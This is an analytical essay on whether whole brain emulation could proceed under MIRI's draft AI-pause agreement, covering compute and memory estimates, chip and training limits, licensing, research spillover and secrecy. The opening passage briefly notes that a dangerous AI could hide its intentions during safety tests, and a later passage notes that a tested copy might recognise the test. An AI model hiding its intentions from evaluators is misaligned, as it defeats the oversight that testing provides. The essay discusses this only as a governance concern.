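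AI might be especially prone to this because nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe. A dangerous AI could hide its intentions during tests, so companies might be unable to meet a strict standard of proof for decades or even centuries. The longer the pause lasted, the more governments would also fear a sudden jump in capabilities when they lifted it.

The critic thought that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require something close to a world government. Tax havens survive even though most governments would like to end them, because a country can attract money by undercutting other countries' taxes. A country that broke an AI ban might gain far more. Preventing violations could require surveillance intrusive enough to damage political life long after the pause ended.

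One reply was that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. If so, the pause is less likely to become permanent but more likely to end before emulation is ready. If a pause has a constant 2.3 percent chance of ending each year, it has an even chance of lasting 30 years and a 10 percent chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance of ending is 10 percent for the first five years and 1 percent after that, the chance of lasting a century rises to 23 percent. A pause that became secure enough to last until emulation was ready could therefore also become hard to end.

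A long pause would do harm even if it ended as planned. Amodei moved from biology to AI because he expected it to speed up the search for treatments, and the critic of long pauses hoped it would cure diseases and slow ageing. About 2 billion people will probably die in the next 30 years. If unrestricted AI would have saved a tenth of them, a 30-year pause would lead to 200 million deaths. That is 2.5 percent of the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Counting only those people, the pause would have to cut the risk of human extinction by more than 2.5 percentage points to save more lives than it lost, on average. If AI would have saved half of the 2 billion, the pause would have to cut the risk by more than 12.5 points.

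People who give equal weight to future generations would accept a much longer delay. Bostrom argued about two decades ago that a utilitarian could find it worthwhile to wait more than 10 million years if doing so cut existential risk by one percentage point. The critic objected that this treats people alive today as replaceable. The systems that the MIRI draft permits would reduce the harm from delay, but the draft would rule out the more capable general systems that might have helped medicine most.

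## Running an emulation under limits on AI computing

If a pause held until emulation was ready, the emulated people would probably run on AI chips, which the pause would restrict. The MIRI draft agreement has rules about where owners may keep these chips, what the chips may compute, how fast they may exchange data and how many new ones factories may make. Whether an emulated person could run under those rules depends on how much computing a brain emulation needs.

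### How much detail a brain needs

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that emulating a human brain would require between 10^15 and 10^30 FLOP/s, or about one to one quadrillion H100s.

The range is so wide because nobody knows which biological details matter. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the simplest spiking neuron model takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. At that rate, 86 billion neurons need between 3 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s, not counting their synapses. A model that tracks the flow of ions takes from hundreds to more than a thousand operations per millisecond, and dividing each neuron into compartments multiplies that figure. The most detailed simulations would track individual atoms, but these usually cover a few microseconds at most, and Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to emulate even one neuron this way.

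They also work out a case between these extremes, with five compartments per neuron and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. The computer updates everything 10,000 times per simulated second, or once every 0.1 milliseconds. Each update takes about 345 operations per neuron and 8 per synapse:

- Neurons: 86 billion × 345 × 10,000 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- Synapses: 170 trillion × 8 × 10,000 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

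The total is still about 1.4 × 10^19 operations a second, because synapses account for 98 percent of it. An H100's ordinary circuits perform about 67 trillion operations a second, so the emulation would need about 209,000 chips. At the H100's rated speed for AI it would need only about 14,000, but that speed comes from circuits that multiply large, dense tables of numbers, and a brain simulation can't use those circuits. Reading every synapse's data from memory 10,000 times a second could take millions of chips.

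### Skipping the idle synapses

Nearly all of that work is wasted. If the average neuron fires about once a second, almost every update finds that nothing has happened at the synapse. Between signals, a synapse's state fades according to a known formula, so the computer can leave it alone and calculate its current state when the next signal arrives. This takes about 100 operations per signal, instead of 80,000 per second. The synapses' share falls to

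170 trillion × 100 ≈ 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

The neurons still need continuous updating, which brings the total to about 3.2 × 10^17.

The practical saving would probably be smaller. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that managing huge numbers of separate signals adds overhead, and that most brain-simulation software doesn't yet support this method well. Their model also leaves out long-term learning. Adding update rules for it would roughly double the original load, to 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If skipping idle synapses cut that load by a factor of 10 to 50, and less precise arithmetic halved it again, a learning emulation would need roughly 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s. About 4,500 to 15,000 H100s could do that much arithmetic.

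Memory then becomes the tighter limit, because the computer has to store every synapse whether or not it is active. If the emulation can learn, each synapse takes about 32 bytes, for a total of more than 5 petabytes. Storing the numbers at lower precision could reduce this to about 3.5 petabytes, which would fill about 40,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Deleting the weakest synapses might cut this to 20,000 H100s, or even 10,000, but nobody has tested whether a detailed brain model would still behave correctly without them.

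### The largest simulations so far

Lu, Du and colleagues simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics chips (*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, 2022; published in a journal in 2024). One second of brain activity took 118.8 seconds to compute when the neurons fired about 30 times a second, and 65 seconds when they fired about seven times a second. At these speeds, an emulated person would need 65 to 119 years to live through one year.

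Their model was also much simpler than an emulation would be. It had 47.8 trillion synapses, little more than a quarter of the number above, and none of them could learn. The chips had 224 terabytes of memory in total, about a sixteenth of the 3.5 petabytes a learning emulation might need. Lu and colleagues say the speed of memory and of communication between chips limits how realistic simulations can be.

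*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) met the same obstacles in a larger run. It simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion fixed synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. Just fitting the simulation in memory took at least 4,608 nodes, which together hold about 2.7 petabytes. On 18,432 nodes it sustained 24.44 quadrillion operations a second, about 1 percent of their peak speed, so more arithmetic power would have helped very little.

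In a test on a small part of the brain, Feng and colleagues also cut memory use to 21.8 percent by recalculating synapses when needed instead of storing them. This works because their synapses are generated randomly from a starting number, and the same number always regenerates the same connections. A real person's wiring isn't random, and learning would keep changing it, so an emulation would have to store it. Compressing the index of connections cut memory use only to 65 percent, but might work for real wiring too.

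### Applying the draft agreement

The draft limits an unmonitored cluster to 16 chips, and an emulation on 20,000 H100s would use 1,250 times that many. Its operators couldn't get around the limit by spreading the chips among many buildings, because Scher and colleagues count chips that work together over a network as one cluster. The emulation could therefore run legally only at a monitored site.

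Even there, an emulation might break the limits on training. The draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts an AI's parameters through learning. If lawyers counted an emulated person as an AI and the person's synapses as parameters, the training run would last as long as the person could learn. The table uses that reading and assumes the emulation runs at normal speed.

| Emulation | FLOP/s | H100s | Multiple of the 16-chip limit | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
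|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly compressed | 10^15 | About 1, by arithmetic alone | Within the limit | 32 years |
| Learning, low estimate | 3 × 10^17 | 10,000 | 625 | 39 days |
| Learning, middle estimate | 6 × 10^17 | 20,000 | 1,250 | 19 days |
| Learning, high estimate | 10^18 | 40,000 | 2,500 | 12 days |
| Learning, with every synapse updated at every step | 3 × 10^19 | At least 450,000 | At least 28,000 | 9 hours |

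A learning emulation would pass 10^22 FLOP within its first ten hours, at which point it would need official approval, and it would become illegal after 12 to 39 days. Ten emulated people working for ten years would use about 1 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, at least ten times as much as a frontier training run of 10^26 FLOP. Governments would have to exempt emulations from the training limits or keep them frozen.

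### Slower connections between chips

Training an AI model requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished one. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors could require slower connections with longer delays at monitored sites, so that existing AI could keep running but nobody could train a new model. A copy of a current model might need only 8 to 16 chips, with fast connections only among them. But an emulation spread over 20,000 chips would need fast connections throughout the site, much as a large training run does.

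Each chip would hold about 4.3 million neurons, and updating them would take about 11 microseconds. At normal speed, the chips would have 100 microseconds to finish each step, which leaves 89 for exchanging signals and updating synapses. At five times normal speed, they would have 20 microseconds, which leaves nine. At ten times normal speed, they would have 10 microseconds and couldn't finish updating the neurons in time, so an early emulation would probably run at most at about five times the speed of a living person.

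*OACM* (2026), a proposal for faster brain simulation, identifies frequent synchronisation and irregular communication as the main problems at large scale. Signals take time to travel along axons, so many simulated messages don't have to arrive immediately. In the simulation by Feng and colleagues, the average message was not due until about 76 steps after it was sent, though some were due at the next step. Their software sent messages early when the network was quiet and bundled small ones together, which improved performance by 59 to 262 percent over a standard method.

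A rough calculation shows how much a speed limit could hurt. Suppose each neuron fires once a second, each signal takes eight bytes, and it has to reach 100 of the 2,500 eight-chip servers. Each server would then send

86 billion × 100 × 8 bytes ÷ 2,500 ≈ 28 gigabytes per second,

or about 220 gigabits. LineShine's nodes can each handle 1,600 gigabits, so today's networks are fast enough if the software bundles messages well. The draft names no speed limit for monitored sites, but it uses 25 gigabits a second as one test of whether computers form a single cluster. If inspectors held each server to that speed, the emulation would run about nine times slower than a living person.

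### Frozen hardware

The draft would also restrict research into making AI chips and designing better ones. The United States and China could jointly cap how many AI chips are made each year, though Scher and colleagues intend the cap to allow for replacing old chips and modest growth in approved uses.

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, 20,000 chips would cost $625 million. If the computing power a dollar buys kept growing by 30 percent a year, the same capacity would cost about $9 million after 16 years. The real saving would probably be smaller, since memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Under a freeze, the price might stay near $625 million. That is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that a first human emulation might cost, but the chips to run a hundred emulated people would cost $62.5 billion.

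The chips would also wear out. If they lasted five years, each 20,000-chip emulation would need 4,000 replacements a year, costing $125 million. The cap in the draft could allow for these replacements. Scher and colleagues also discuss a complete ban on new AI chips, which they would consider if governments couldn't track production. The next table starts from a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2026 and shows how many emulations the surviving chips could run if nobody used them for anything else.

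| Share of chips that fail each year | Emulations possible after 16 years | Emulations possible after 38 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | About 370 | About 36 |
| 20 percent | About 56 | None |

At the faster failure rate, only about 8,000 working chips would be left in the world by the end of a 38-year crash programme. Governments could prevent this shortage by storing new chips when the ban began, with enough spares to keep the first emulations running. They would then have to guard the stockpile, because it could also be used to train AI.

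### An emulation small enough to hide

An emulation that needed only 10^15 FLOP/s would raise the opposite problem, because inspectors would have no routine way of knowing it existed. By the draft's measure, which counts arithmetic and ignores memory, it would need only one chip, and anyone may keep up to 16 without inspection. It could learn for almost four months before it legally needed approval, and for 32 years before its training became large enough to be banned.

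Nobody knows how to make a brain emulation, or whether a small neural network trained to imitate one would stay faithful to it. Memory could also be an obstacle. The 2008 roadmap's lowest estimate of the memory needed was about 600 terabytes, and 16 H100s have 1.3 terabytes. The owner could legally add ordinary memory and disks, but these are slower and might slow the emulation.

If developers solved these problems, a private laboratory could secretly run up to 16 emulated copies of an AI researcher and have them work on the algorithms that the pause forbids. A widely cited estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities is also about 10^15 FLOP/s. A working emulation of that size would be strong evidence that 16 chips could also run human-level AI, and governments would probably have to lower the limit for everyone.

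### Licensed sites

The simplest way to allow a large emulation is to license particular sites to run it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes several tools that could support this, including tamper-proof limits on a chip's operations and chips that need a licence to keep working. If each licence allowed 10^24 operations, it would cover 12 to 39 days of an emulated person's life, so the licensing body would have to keep renewing it.

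A licensed site could also train dangerous AI. At half their rated speed, 20,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about four months. Limiting the connections between chips would make this harder, but it would also slow the emulation.

Limiting arithmetic, which the draft also allows, would make more sense. An emulation limited by memory would use only about 3 percent of its chips' rated AI speed. If inspectors capped the chips at 5 percent, the emulation could run normally, while the 10^26 FLOP training run would take more than three years. The cap would also stop anyone from running the emulated person at more than about 1.7 times normal speed. Inspections would still be needed, since the site could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in 12 days.

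Some of the inspection methods Scher and colleagues propose would be awkward to use on a person. Inspectors might repeat a declared computation to check that the owner described it correctly. With an emulation, this would mean making a second copy of the person live through the same events. Inspectors could limit this by repeating only a few randomly chosen seconds. Their draft would also let the United States and China switch chips off remotely if they couldn't verify how a site was using them. Chip memory loses its contents without power, so the person would lose everything they experienced since the last saved copy.

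A government might prefer to use its own supercomputer. El Capitan, an American machine, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and performs 1.74 × 10^18 FLOP/s, so in theory it could hold a learning emulation. Scher and colleagues would monitor every supercomputer, but would accept less intrusive inspections at sites important to national security. Lighter inspections might reassure the machine's owner, but they would make it harder for foreign governments to tell whether the machine was running an emulated person or training AI.

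### Special-purpose chips and slower running

Chips designed for brain simulation could reduce the need for AI hardware. Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate spiking neurons, compute mainly when a signal arrives. Intel's Hala Point, the largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these systems could hold as many neurons as a human brain, but matching its synapses would take more than 1,300. Lu and colleagues doubt that current neuromorphic systems could handle the brain's long and uneven connections at full scale.

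A better design would combine petabytes of fast memory with just enough computing power to emulate one person. A machine that performed 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s would count as 300 to 1,000 H100-equivalents under the draft's measure. It would still exceed the limit for unmonitored hardware, at 19 to 63 times that limit, but it would be much less useful for training AI than 20,000 H100s.

Developing such a machine could break the agreement, because the draft restricts the design of more efficient AI chips and defines AI chips to include hardware that people could adapt for AI. The concern that the machine could advance AI is reasonable, since Feng and colleagues say their simulator could help researchers develop brain-inspired algorithms and hardware, and a chip that simulates neurons efficiently might also run a new kind of AI efficiently. Governments could finish the chip before the pause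 began, but they would have to choose the design before anyone knew which biological details an emulation needed.

Running the emulation at a tenth of normal speed would not cut the number of chips tenfold, because most of the chips are there to provide memory and the emulation would still need to store 3.5 petabytes. Its operators could move some of the data to cheaper memory. They could also use slower connections, because the chips would have a millisecond to finish each step. But alignment work that would take ten years at normal speed would take a century.

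Running a detailed emulation slowly wouldn't bring it under the 16-chip limit either. Even with unlimited fast memory, 16 H100s would run it 280 to 930 times slower than a living brain, so one day of thought would take between nine months and two and a half years. If the chips had to fetch the synapse data from disks at 100 gigabytes a second, each second of thought would take about 30 hours.

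## Separating permitted emulation research from banned AI research

A licensed machine would be useless if the research limits in MIRI's draft agreement stopped people from finding out what to run on it. Emulation researchers would spend much of a pause studying how brains learn, which AI developers would also like to know.

### What the draft would allow

Scher and colleagues define AI as a computational system "that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions" in the physical, social or digital world. An emulated person or mouse would do all of these things. The wording comes from Senator Chuck Grassley's bill to protect AI whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues call it "possibly too broad", since it might cover a spellchecker. They went beyond machine learning because, if the agreement banned only that, developers might look for another route to superintelligence.

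A system that counts as AI is subject to the draft's limits on training, but isn't automatically illegal. The draft also forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", and defines it as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An ordinary emulated person wouldn't meet that definition, but one whose operators had enhanced them far enough might, so the last step of the emulation plan could violate the agreement.

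The research rules are narrower and restrict work that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make cheating harder to detect. Restricted topics include better methods for training general-purpose AI, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips. Officials would classify each topic as controlled, meaning work could continue under monitoring, or banned. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish banned research.

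Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis and scientific discovery, would stay legal if it didn't advance general cognitive abilities. The head of the technical body could also exempt medical technology and other safe activities from the training limits, even for training runs above 10^24 FLOP, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption.

These provisions allow an emulation programme but do not guarantee that it could continue. The notes to the draft name connectomics and brain-inspired AI among the fields that officials might restrict later if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change which research is restricted for 30 days. Both governments would have to agree to extend the change.

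Nobody has yet worked out the boundaries in detail. One reader summed up the draft's research rules as having a committee decide what counts as research towards human-level AI and then ban it. One of the draft's authors replied that the team didn't have good answers about the details. A later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), catalogues 28 ways to check or support compliance, but deliberately leaves open which research governments should ban.

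### Where the two fields overlap

Tracing software overlaps least with frontier AI, because a network trained to follow axons through an image can't do much else. But the tools built to support it can also be used in AI research. Google Research's *Ten years of neuroscience at Google yields maps of human brain* describes TensorStore, a program Google developed to manage huge brain-mapping datasets. Developers throughout machine learning now use it. That probably helps AI only a little, since better storage doesn't make a model more intelligent.

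Models that predict brain activity are closer to frontier AI. Researchers train them on long recordings to predict what neurons will do next, and a design that does this well might also work on text. At Foresight Institute's 2023 workshop, Robert McIntyre suggested developing transformers with infinite context windows to capture how brains change with experience. A context window is the amount of material a model can process at once, and AI companies also want longer ones.

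The brain's update rules matter most because they may partly explain why people learn from much less data than AI systems need. Scher and colleagues point out this gap, which suggests that far more efficient algorithms exist. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly 150,000 times as many.

Investors are already funding brain-inspired AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026), Flourish is developing models that would use much less power than today's language models. Lower power use would make AI easier to hide from inspectors. At $30 million a year, the whole emulation field would take about 17 years to spend the $500 million that Flourish reportedly raised in one round.

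A similar problem would arise at the end of the programme if researchers compressed an emulation into a small neural network. A network that could faithfully imitate the emulated person would be a general-purpose AI with human abilities that took little compute to run, which is what the pause is meant to prevent.

The table gives a reading of how the draft would treat typical projects.

| Project | Likely status | Reason |
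|---|---|---|
| Preserving, staining and imaging brains | Allowed | It produces no AI |
| Training a tracing model | Allowed, with approval above 10^22 FLOP | It is a narrow scientific tool |
| Mapping a connectome | Allowed at first | Officials could restrict connectomics later |
| Training a model to predict brain activity | Disputed | The purpose is scientific, but the design might improve general AI |
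| Measuring update rules | Disputed | Emulation needs them, but they might make AI training cheaper |
| Running an emulated animal or person that learns | Disputed | It fits the definition of AI and could exceed the training limits |
| Training a general-purpose model with a rule copied from the brain | Banned | It improves a method for training general AI |
| Compressing an emulated person into a small network | Banned | It creates cheap general-purpose AI |
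| Designing an efficient emulation chip that could also run AI | Banned | The draft restricts better AI chips |

An emulation programme could do without some of the disputed projects, but it would have to measure update rules and run emulations that learn.

### The danger of partial success

Bostrom made an early version of the spillover argument in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation in 2014. He expected emulation research to produce two worse things before it produced a faithful copy of anyone: neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's principles without copying a particular brain, and a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind. He considered neuromorphic AI an undesirable route to superintelligence because its builders could succeed without fully understanding what they had built.

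A more recent critic considers emulation research dangerous when it is between 5 and 95 percent complete. Research that has barely begun gives AI developers little to use, and a finished emulation might help protect humanity. In between, researchers could extract some of the brain's abilities without being able to reproduce a person. The critic expects this stage to be long because emulation has many separate parts, and researchers will solve the easier ones first. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron might be useful to AI developers, who have more practice than neuroscientists at turning such findings into working systems.

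Researchers could try to shorten this stage by using machine learning to adjust the parts they didn't understand until the emulation performed well. The critic thinks this would make things worse, because it is easier to find an algorithm that works than to find the one people have. The emulation would become more capable without becoming more human. It might behave like the original person for 30 seconds and then gradually diverge, which would weaken the case for trusting it to have human values.

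The critic also considers copying a brain without trying to understand it, but the practical shortcuts all depend on understanding how the brain works, and anyone who could copy a whole brain could copy a useful part of one much sooner.

A pause would weaken this argument, because AI companies couldn't legally use emulation researchers' discoveries. Hidden projects could still use them, and so could everyone else if the pause collapsed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. If a pause slowed other research tenfold, one leaked discovery of that size would shorten the protection from a limit on computing by about 18 years.

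### Would emulation research speed up AI by only a day?

Foresight Institute's workshop report noted the concern that emulation research might advance AI without making it safer, and said there was no consensus about it. Binder's estimate of about a day for $100 million of early funding comes from multiplying two shares:

- Neuroscience contributes about 3 percent of AI progress, with a range of 1 to 10 percent.
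- The $100 million would be about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience, which he puts at $1 billion to $2 billion.

The result is

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days,

with a range of 0.2 to 4 days.

Binder bases the 3 percent partly on a list of 20 major innovations in AI. He finds that neuroscience strongly influenced only two, the original idea of a neural network in 1958 and a design for processing images in 1989. He sees no meaningful influence on 13 of the others, including the transformer. He also argues that if neuroscience contributed much more to AI than its share of spending, AI companies would be making an enormous mistake by not funding more of it. His single most likely figure for neuroscience's contribution is zero.

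The critic explains this record by saying that neuroscientists don't yet understand enough of the brain to give AI developers much to use. On that view, the record is weak evidence about what would happen if a programme found the brain's update rules.

Binder allows for a rare breakthrough by supposing a 20 percent chance each decade that neuroscience supplies a missing idea and brings AI forward by five years. That averages one year per decade, or 10 percent, and raises his estimate to about two and a half days. But the $100 million would most likely do nothing, with roughly a one in 700 chance of bringing AI forward by five years. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone may find a one in 700 chance hard to dismiss.

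The estimate also assumes a small investment in a world where AI companies are racing ahead. The crash programme described earlier would cost at least $33 billion, or 330 times as much. Scaling the estimate in proportion gives about eight months, or more than two years if the breakthrough figure is right. These figures probably overstate the effect, because most of the money would go towards emulating the first human.

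A pause could also raise neuroscience's share of AI progress. Scher informally expects a ban to cut the effort going into frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress from every other source fell by that much, while neuroscience kept contributing as much as it does now (3 percent of current progress), AI would advance far more slowly. Neuroscience would then account for between a quarter and three-quarters of the remaining progress. Regulators might therefore have to watch brain research closely during a pause, even if they can reasonably ignore it today.

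### Mapping the brain before learning its rules

Some brain research might make AI safer. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, distinguishes the parts of the brain that run large learning algorithms, which include the cortex and cerebellum, from the hypothalamus and brainstem. He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem produce people's social instincts, among other things. He wants researchers to understand these two regions first, so that anyone who later builds AI with brain-like learning will know how to give it something like compassion.

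He therefore favours brain mapping but hopes that understanding of the cortex comes late. A map of the cortex mostly records what one brain has learned, much like the weights of a trained AI model, and reveals only indirectly how it learned. Maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem would be more useful, because those regions contain hundreds of specialised circuits that few researchers measure.

Marblestone and Payne likewise argue in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that these circuits could guide the design of reward functions, the scoring rules that steer an AI during training. Existing maps of mammal cortex omit these deep structures. Their proposal would be another disputed case under the draft, since a better reward function might make a general-purpose AI both safer and more capable.

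Byrnes doesn't expect mapping to solve the spillover problem completely. He thinks anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it would already know enough to build brain-like AI. He hopes researchers will have complete human connectomes in storage before they reach that understanding. Emulation might then arrive at almost the same time as brain-like AI or, with luck and very good secrecy, a few years before it.

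A cautious programme couldn't follow that order, because it would have to test learning in animals before trying a person. On the crash schedule estimated earlier, building an emulated mouse that could learn would take seven years in the fast case and 20 in the slow one. The first emulated person would come nine or 18 years after that. In the meantime, researchers would know how a mammal's brain learns but have no emulated person. They could postpone the work on update rules, but that would delay the animal tests too.

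### Five ways to draw the line

A laboratory studying mouse neurons might discover a rule that lets an artificial network learn from a hundredth of the usual data. The emulation programme would need the rule, but governments would want to stop anyone else from using it. They could base the law on the research's purpose, methods, computing use or results, or on the institution doing it.

| Legal test | What it would permit | How to evade it | How inspectors could check |
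|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research meant for emulation or medicine | Describe AI research as brain research | Compare plans registered in advance with the actual code and experiments |
| Method | Techniques on an approved list | Disguise a new training method as a model of a cell | Review code and training runs |
| Computing | Experiments below a FLOP limit | Test ideas in many small runs | Monitor chips |
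| Output | Results that wouldn't improve general AI | Pass results on privately | Review papers before publication and test AI models for unexplained improvements |
| Institution | Restricted work at licensed laboratories | Leak results or recruit the staff | Place auditors inside, interview staff and protect whistleblowers |

A test of purpose would fail even if everyone were honest, because the mouse laboratory was doing brain research. Registering plans in advance wouldn't help much either, since the discovery wasn't in the plan. The draft partly covers this case by requiring each country to set up a secure way to report and contain accidental discoveries.

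American rules for dangerous biology offer a better model. A 2012 policy required extra review of federally funded research, whatever the scientists intended, if it involved any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and could be expected to have one of seven listed effects, such as making a disease spread more easily. A similar policy for brain research could list topics, such as long-term learning in mammals, and effects, such as cheaper training of general-purpose AI. But while researchers know whether they have a listed virus, they may not know whether a learning rule from mouse neurons would improve AI until someone tries it on an AI model, and that experiment would probably be illegal.

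A test of method has a different weakness, because it could flag permitted emulation research. Scher suggests that AI systems could review a laboratory's code and report only violations, for instance that "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". A model of how synapses change is a training algorithm, so in an emulation laboratory the AI reviewer might report a violation every day. Inspectors would need neuroscientists to judge whether each model came from measurements of real cells, and laboratories would have to keep those measurements for them to check.

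The amount of computing used is the easiest thing to measure, but it is a poor way to separate permitted research from banned research. An early test of the mouse rule might take 10^19 FLOP, a thousandth of the amount that requires approval. One H100 at half speed could finish it in less than six hours. Scher notes that many methods that work in small experiments do poorly at scale, so limits on computing could still stop outsiders from confirming that the rule was useful. Yet the same limits would forbid an emulated person from learning for more than a few weeks.

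Reviewing outputs would let the research continue while keeping the most dangerous results secret. In 2011, after two teams altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, an American advisory board asked journals to leave key details out of the teams' papers. The board changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full. One team had already presented its findings at a conference. Review has to begin when researchers make a discovery, because by the time they submit a paper many people may know about it.

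Nuclear secrecy law applies even earlier. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about making nuclear weapons or producing nuclear power secret from the moment anyone created it, unless officials released it. The law was so broad that Congress had to revise it in 1954 to let private companies develop nuclear power. A similar eight-year delay would use up half of the fast emulation schedule. If governments applied the same secrecy to update rules, it could also cover university research on dementia and memory loss.

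American courts have never settled whether the government can make privately created knowledge secret in this way. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. MIRI's governance team has studied the litigation risks of classifying AI research, including First Amendment challenges.

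### Licensing a few laboratories

Licensing looks the most workable option if governments also keep a list of restricted topics and review everything that leaves the laboratory. Any university could still map brains. Only licensed laboratories could study update rules in mammals or run large emulations that learn, and no one there could use the findings to train a general-purpose model.

The draft would place American and Chinese auditors in projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. As a precedent, Scher cites the American nuclear regulator, which has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. He also suggests that five or more employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no banned research is under way. Whistleblowers could receive rewards, and asylum for their families. But the auditors would learn the laboratory's secrets,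 so either government could get a useful rule from its auditors.

Keeping such a rule secret for the whole programme would be very difficult. Suppose 100 people know it and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking it in any year. The chance that nobody leaks it for 16 years is

0.999^(100 × 16) ≈ 20 percent.

For a 90 percent chance of keeping the secret, each person's yearly risk of leaking it would have to be about one in 15,000. Dividing the work so that fewer people knew the whole rule would help, although it would make mistakes harder to find. Governments could pay former staff well to stay in approved work. An international centre founded in 1994 did something similar for Soviet weapons scientists to discourage them from selling their skills.

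The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and hid its purpose from most of them, but Klaus Fuchs still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government then needed reactors and several more years to make the plutonium for its first test in 1949. By contrast, someone who obtained a better learning rule could use it immediately on the 16 chips that the draft lets anyone keep.

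## Whether emulated people could safely end the pause

A newly emulated alignment researcher would know only as much about alignment as the original did before the scan. Governments could have hired the original without waiting decades and spending tens of billions of dollars on emulation. The emulated person would therefore have to offer more than a living expert could, and other people would have to be able to trust them with that advantage.

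### What the work would cost

Binder's memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, estimates that running an emulated person would cost about $40,000 an hour, the price of renting 20,000 chips at $2 each. At one to five times human speed, an hour's worth of human thinking would cost $8,000 to $40,000. A living expert costs about $200 an hour, so the emulated one would be 40 to 200 times as expensive.

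Binder also compares emulations with AI, noting that the same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a frontier model. That comparison matters less during a pause, when AI has stopped improving and living researchers are the main alternative. But living researchers are still far cheaper, since one emulated person would cost about $350 million a year, enough to employ about 880 experts full-time.

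These are today's prices. If the computing power a dollar buys kept growing by 30 percent a year, an emulation running at five times human speed would cost about $600 an hour after 16 years. That would be $120 per hour of thought, less than the living expert costs. A freeze on chip production would prevent most of this fall in price, so a stricter pause would make emulated people more expensive.

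To justify the cost, emulated people would have to be faster, easier to copy or more intelligent than living researchers. During a pause, speed would help mainly by letting the pause end sooner. If the pause had a 3.3 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 28 percent chance of collapsing before ten more years of alignment work were finished. Emulated people who thought five times as fast could do the work in two years, which would reduce the chance to 6 percent. This applies only to work that is mostly thinking, because experiments and meetings with living people would take as long as before.

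Early writers expected much greater speeds. Salamon described a project that had a four-year lead over its rivals and ran emulated people a thousand times faster than normal, giving them 4,000 years to work on safety. At five times normal speed, the same lead would give them 20 years.

Copying would help if very few people could do the work. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes operators saving an emulated worker at their most productive moment, starting a copy from that state for each short task, and deleting it afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output several times. He also imagined teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods and keeping the best. But a thousand copies would need 20 million H100s, half the number forecast to exist worldwide at the end of 2026. The first programme could probably run only a few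 copies.

### Whether the copy would keep the original's character

The errors Binder fears in a copy could be as small as the effect of a common antidepressant, which alters how people process emotions, or a one-unit difference in a single enzyme, which measurably affects how they think. A copy with such errors might recognise its family and remember its childhood, yet have a different temperament.

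The errors might also be concentrated where they matter most, in the parts of the brain that shape a person's values. Benson-Tilsen, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, considers the risk of altered values much higher for emulation than for other ways of making people smarter. The structures beneath the cortex strongly influence what people value and are more varied than the cortex, so they would take more work to model accurately. Researchers might therefore produce a copy that reasoned well before they produced one that also had the right values, and tests of reasoning would not reveal the difference.

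There is no agreed standard for judging an emulation's accuracy, and one researcher quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute worried that people might hand over control of their lives to a digital model that wasn't really them.

Operators could test an emulated person's character more thoroughly than a living person's. Shulman suggests putting copies through staged situations while watching the software that runs them. If a copy gave in to none of 3,000 staged temptations, testers could be 95 percent confident that it would give in to fewer than one in 1,000 similar ones. That confidence might not extend to real temptations, because no test can offer someone real power over the world, and an intelligent copy might guess that it was being tested.

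Even a perfect copy would live in conditions no human has experienced. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes an emulated person as very powerful and cut off from humanity, but expects them to be mostly aligned and considers the risk worth taking given the danger from AI. Running several emulated people together would reduce the isolation, but they would still face the strain of knowing that other copies of them existed and that the operators could switch them off.

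Binder doubts that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI. Researchers can already see much of what happens inside a language model, and by the time emulation arrived they would have spent far more effort on aligning and testing AI. Part of this advantage is temporary, since the operators of an emulation could also read the state of every neuron, though they would have less practice at interpreting it.

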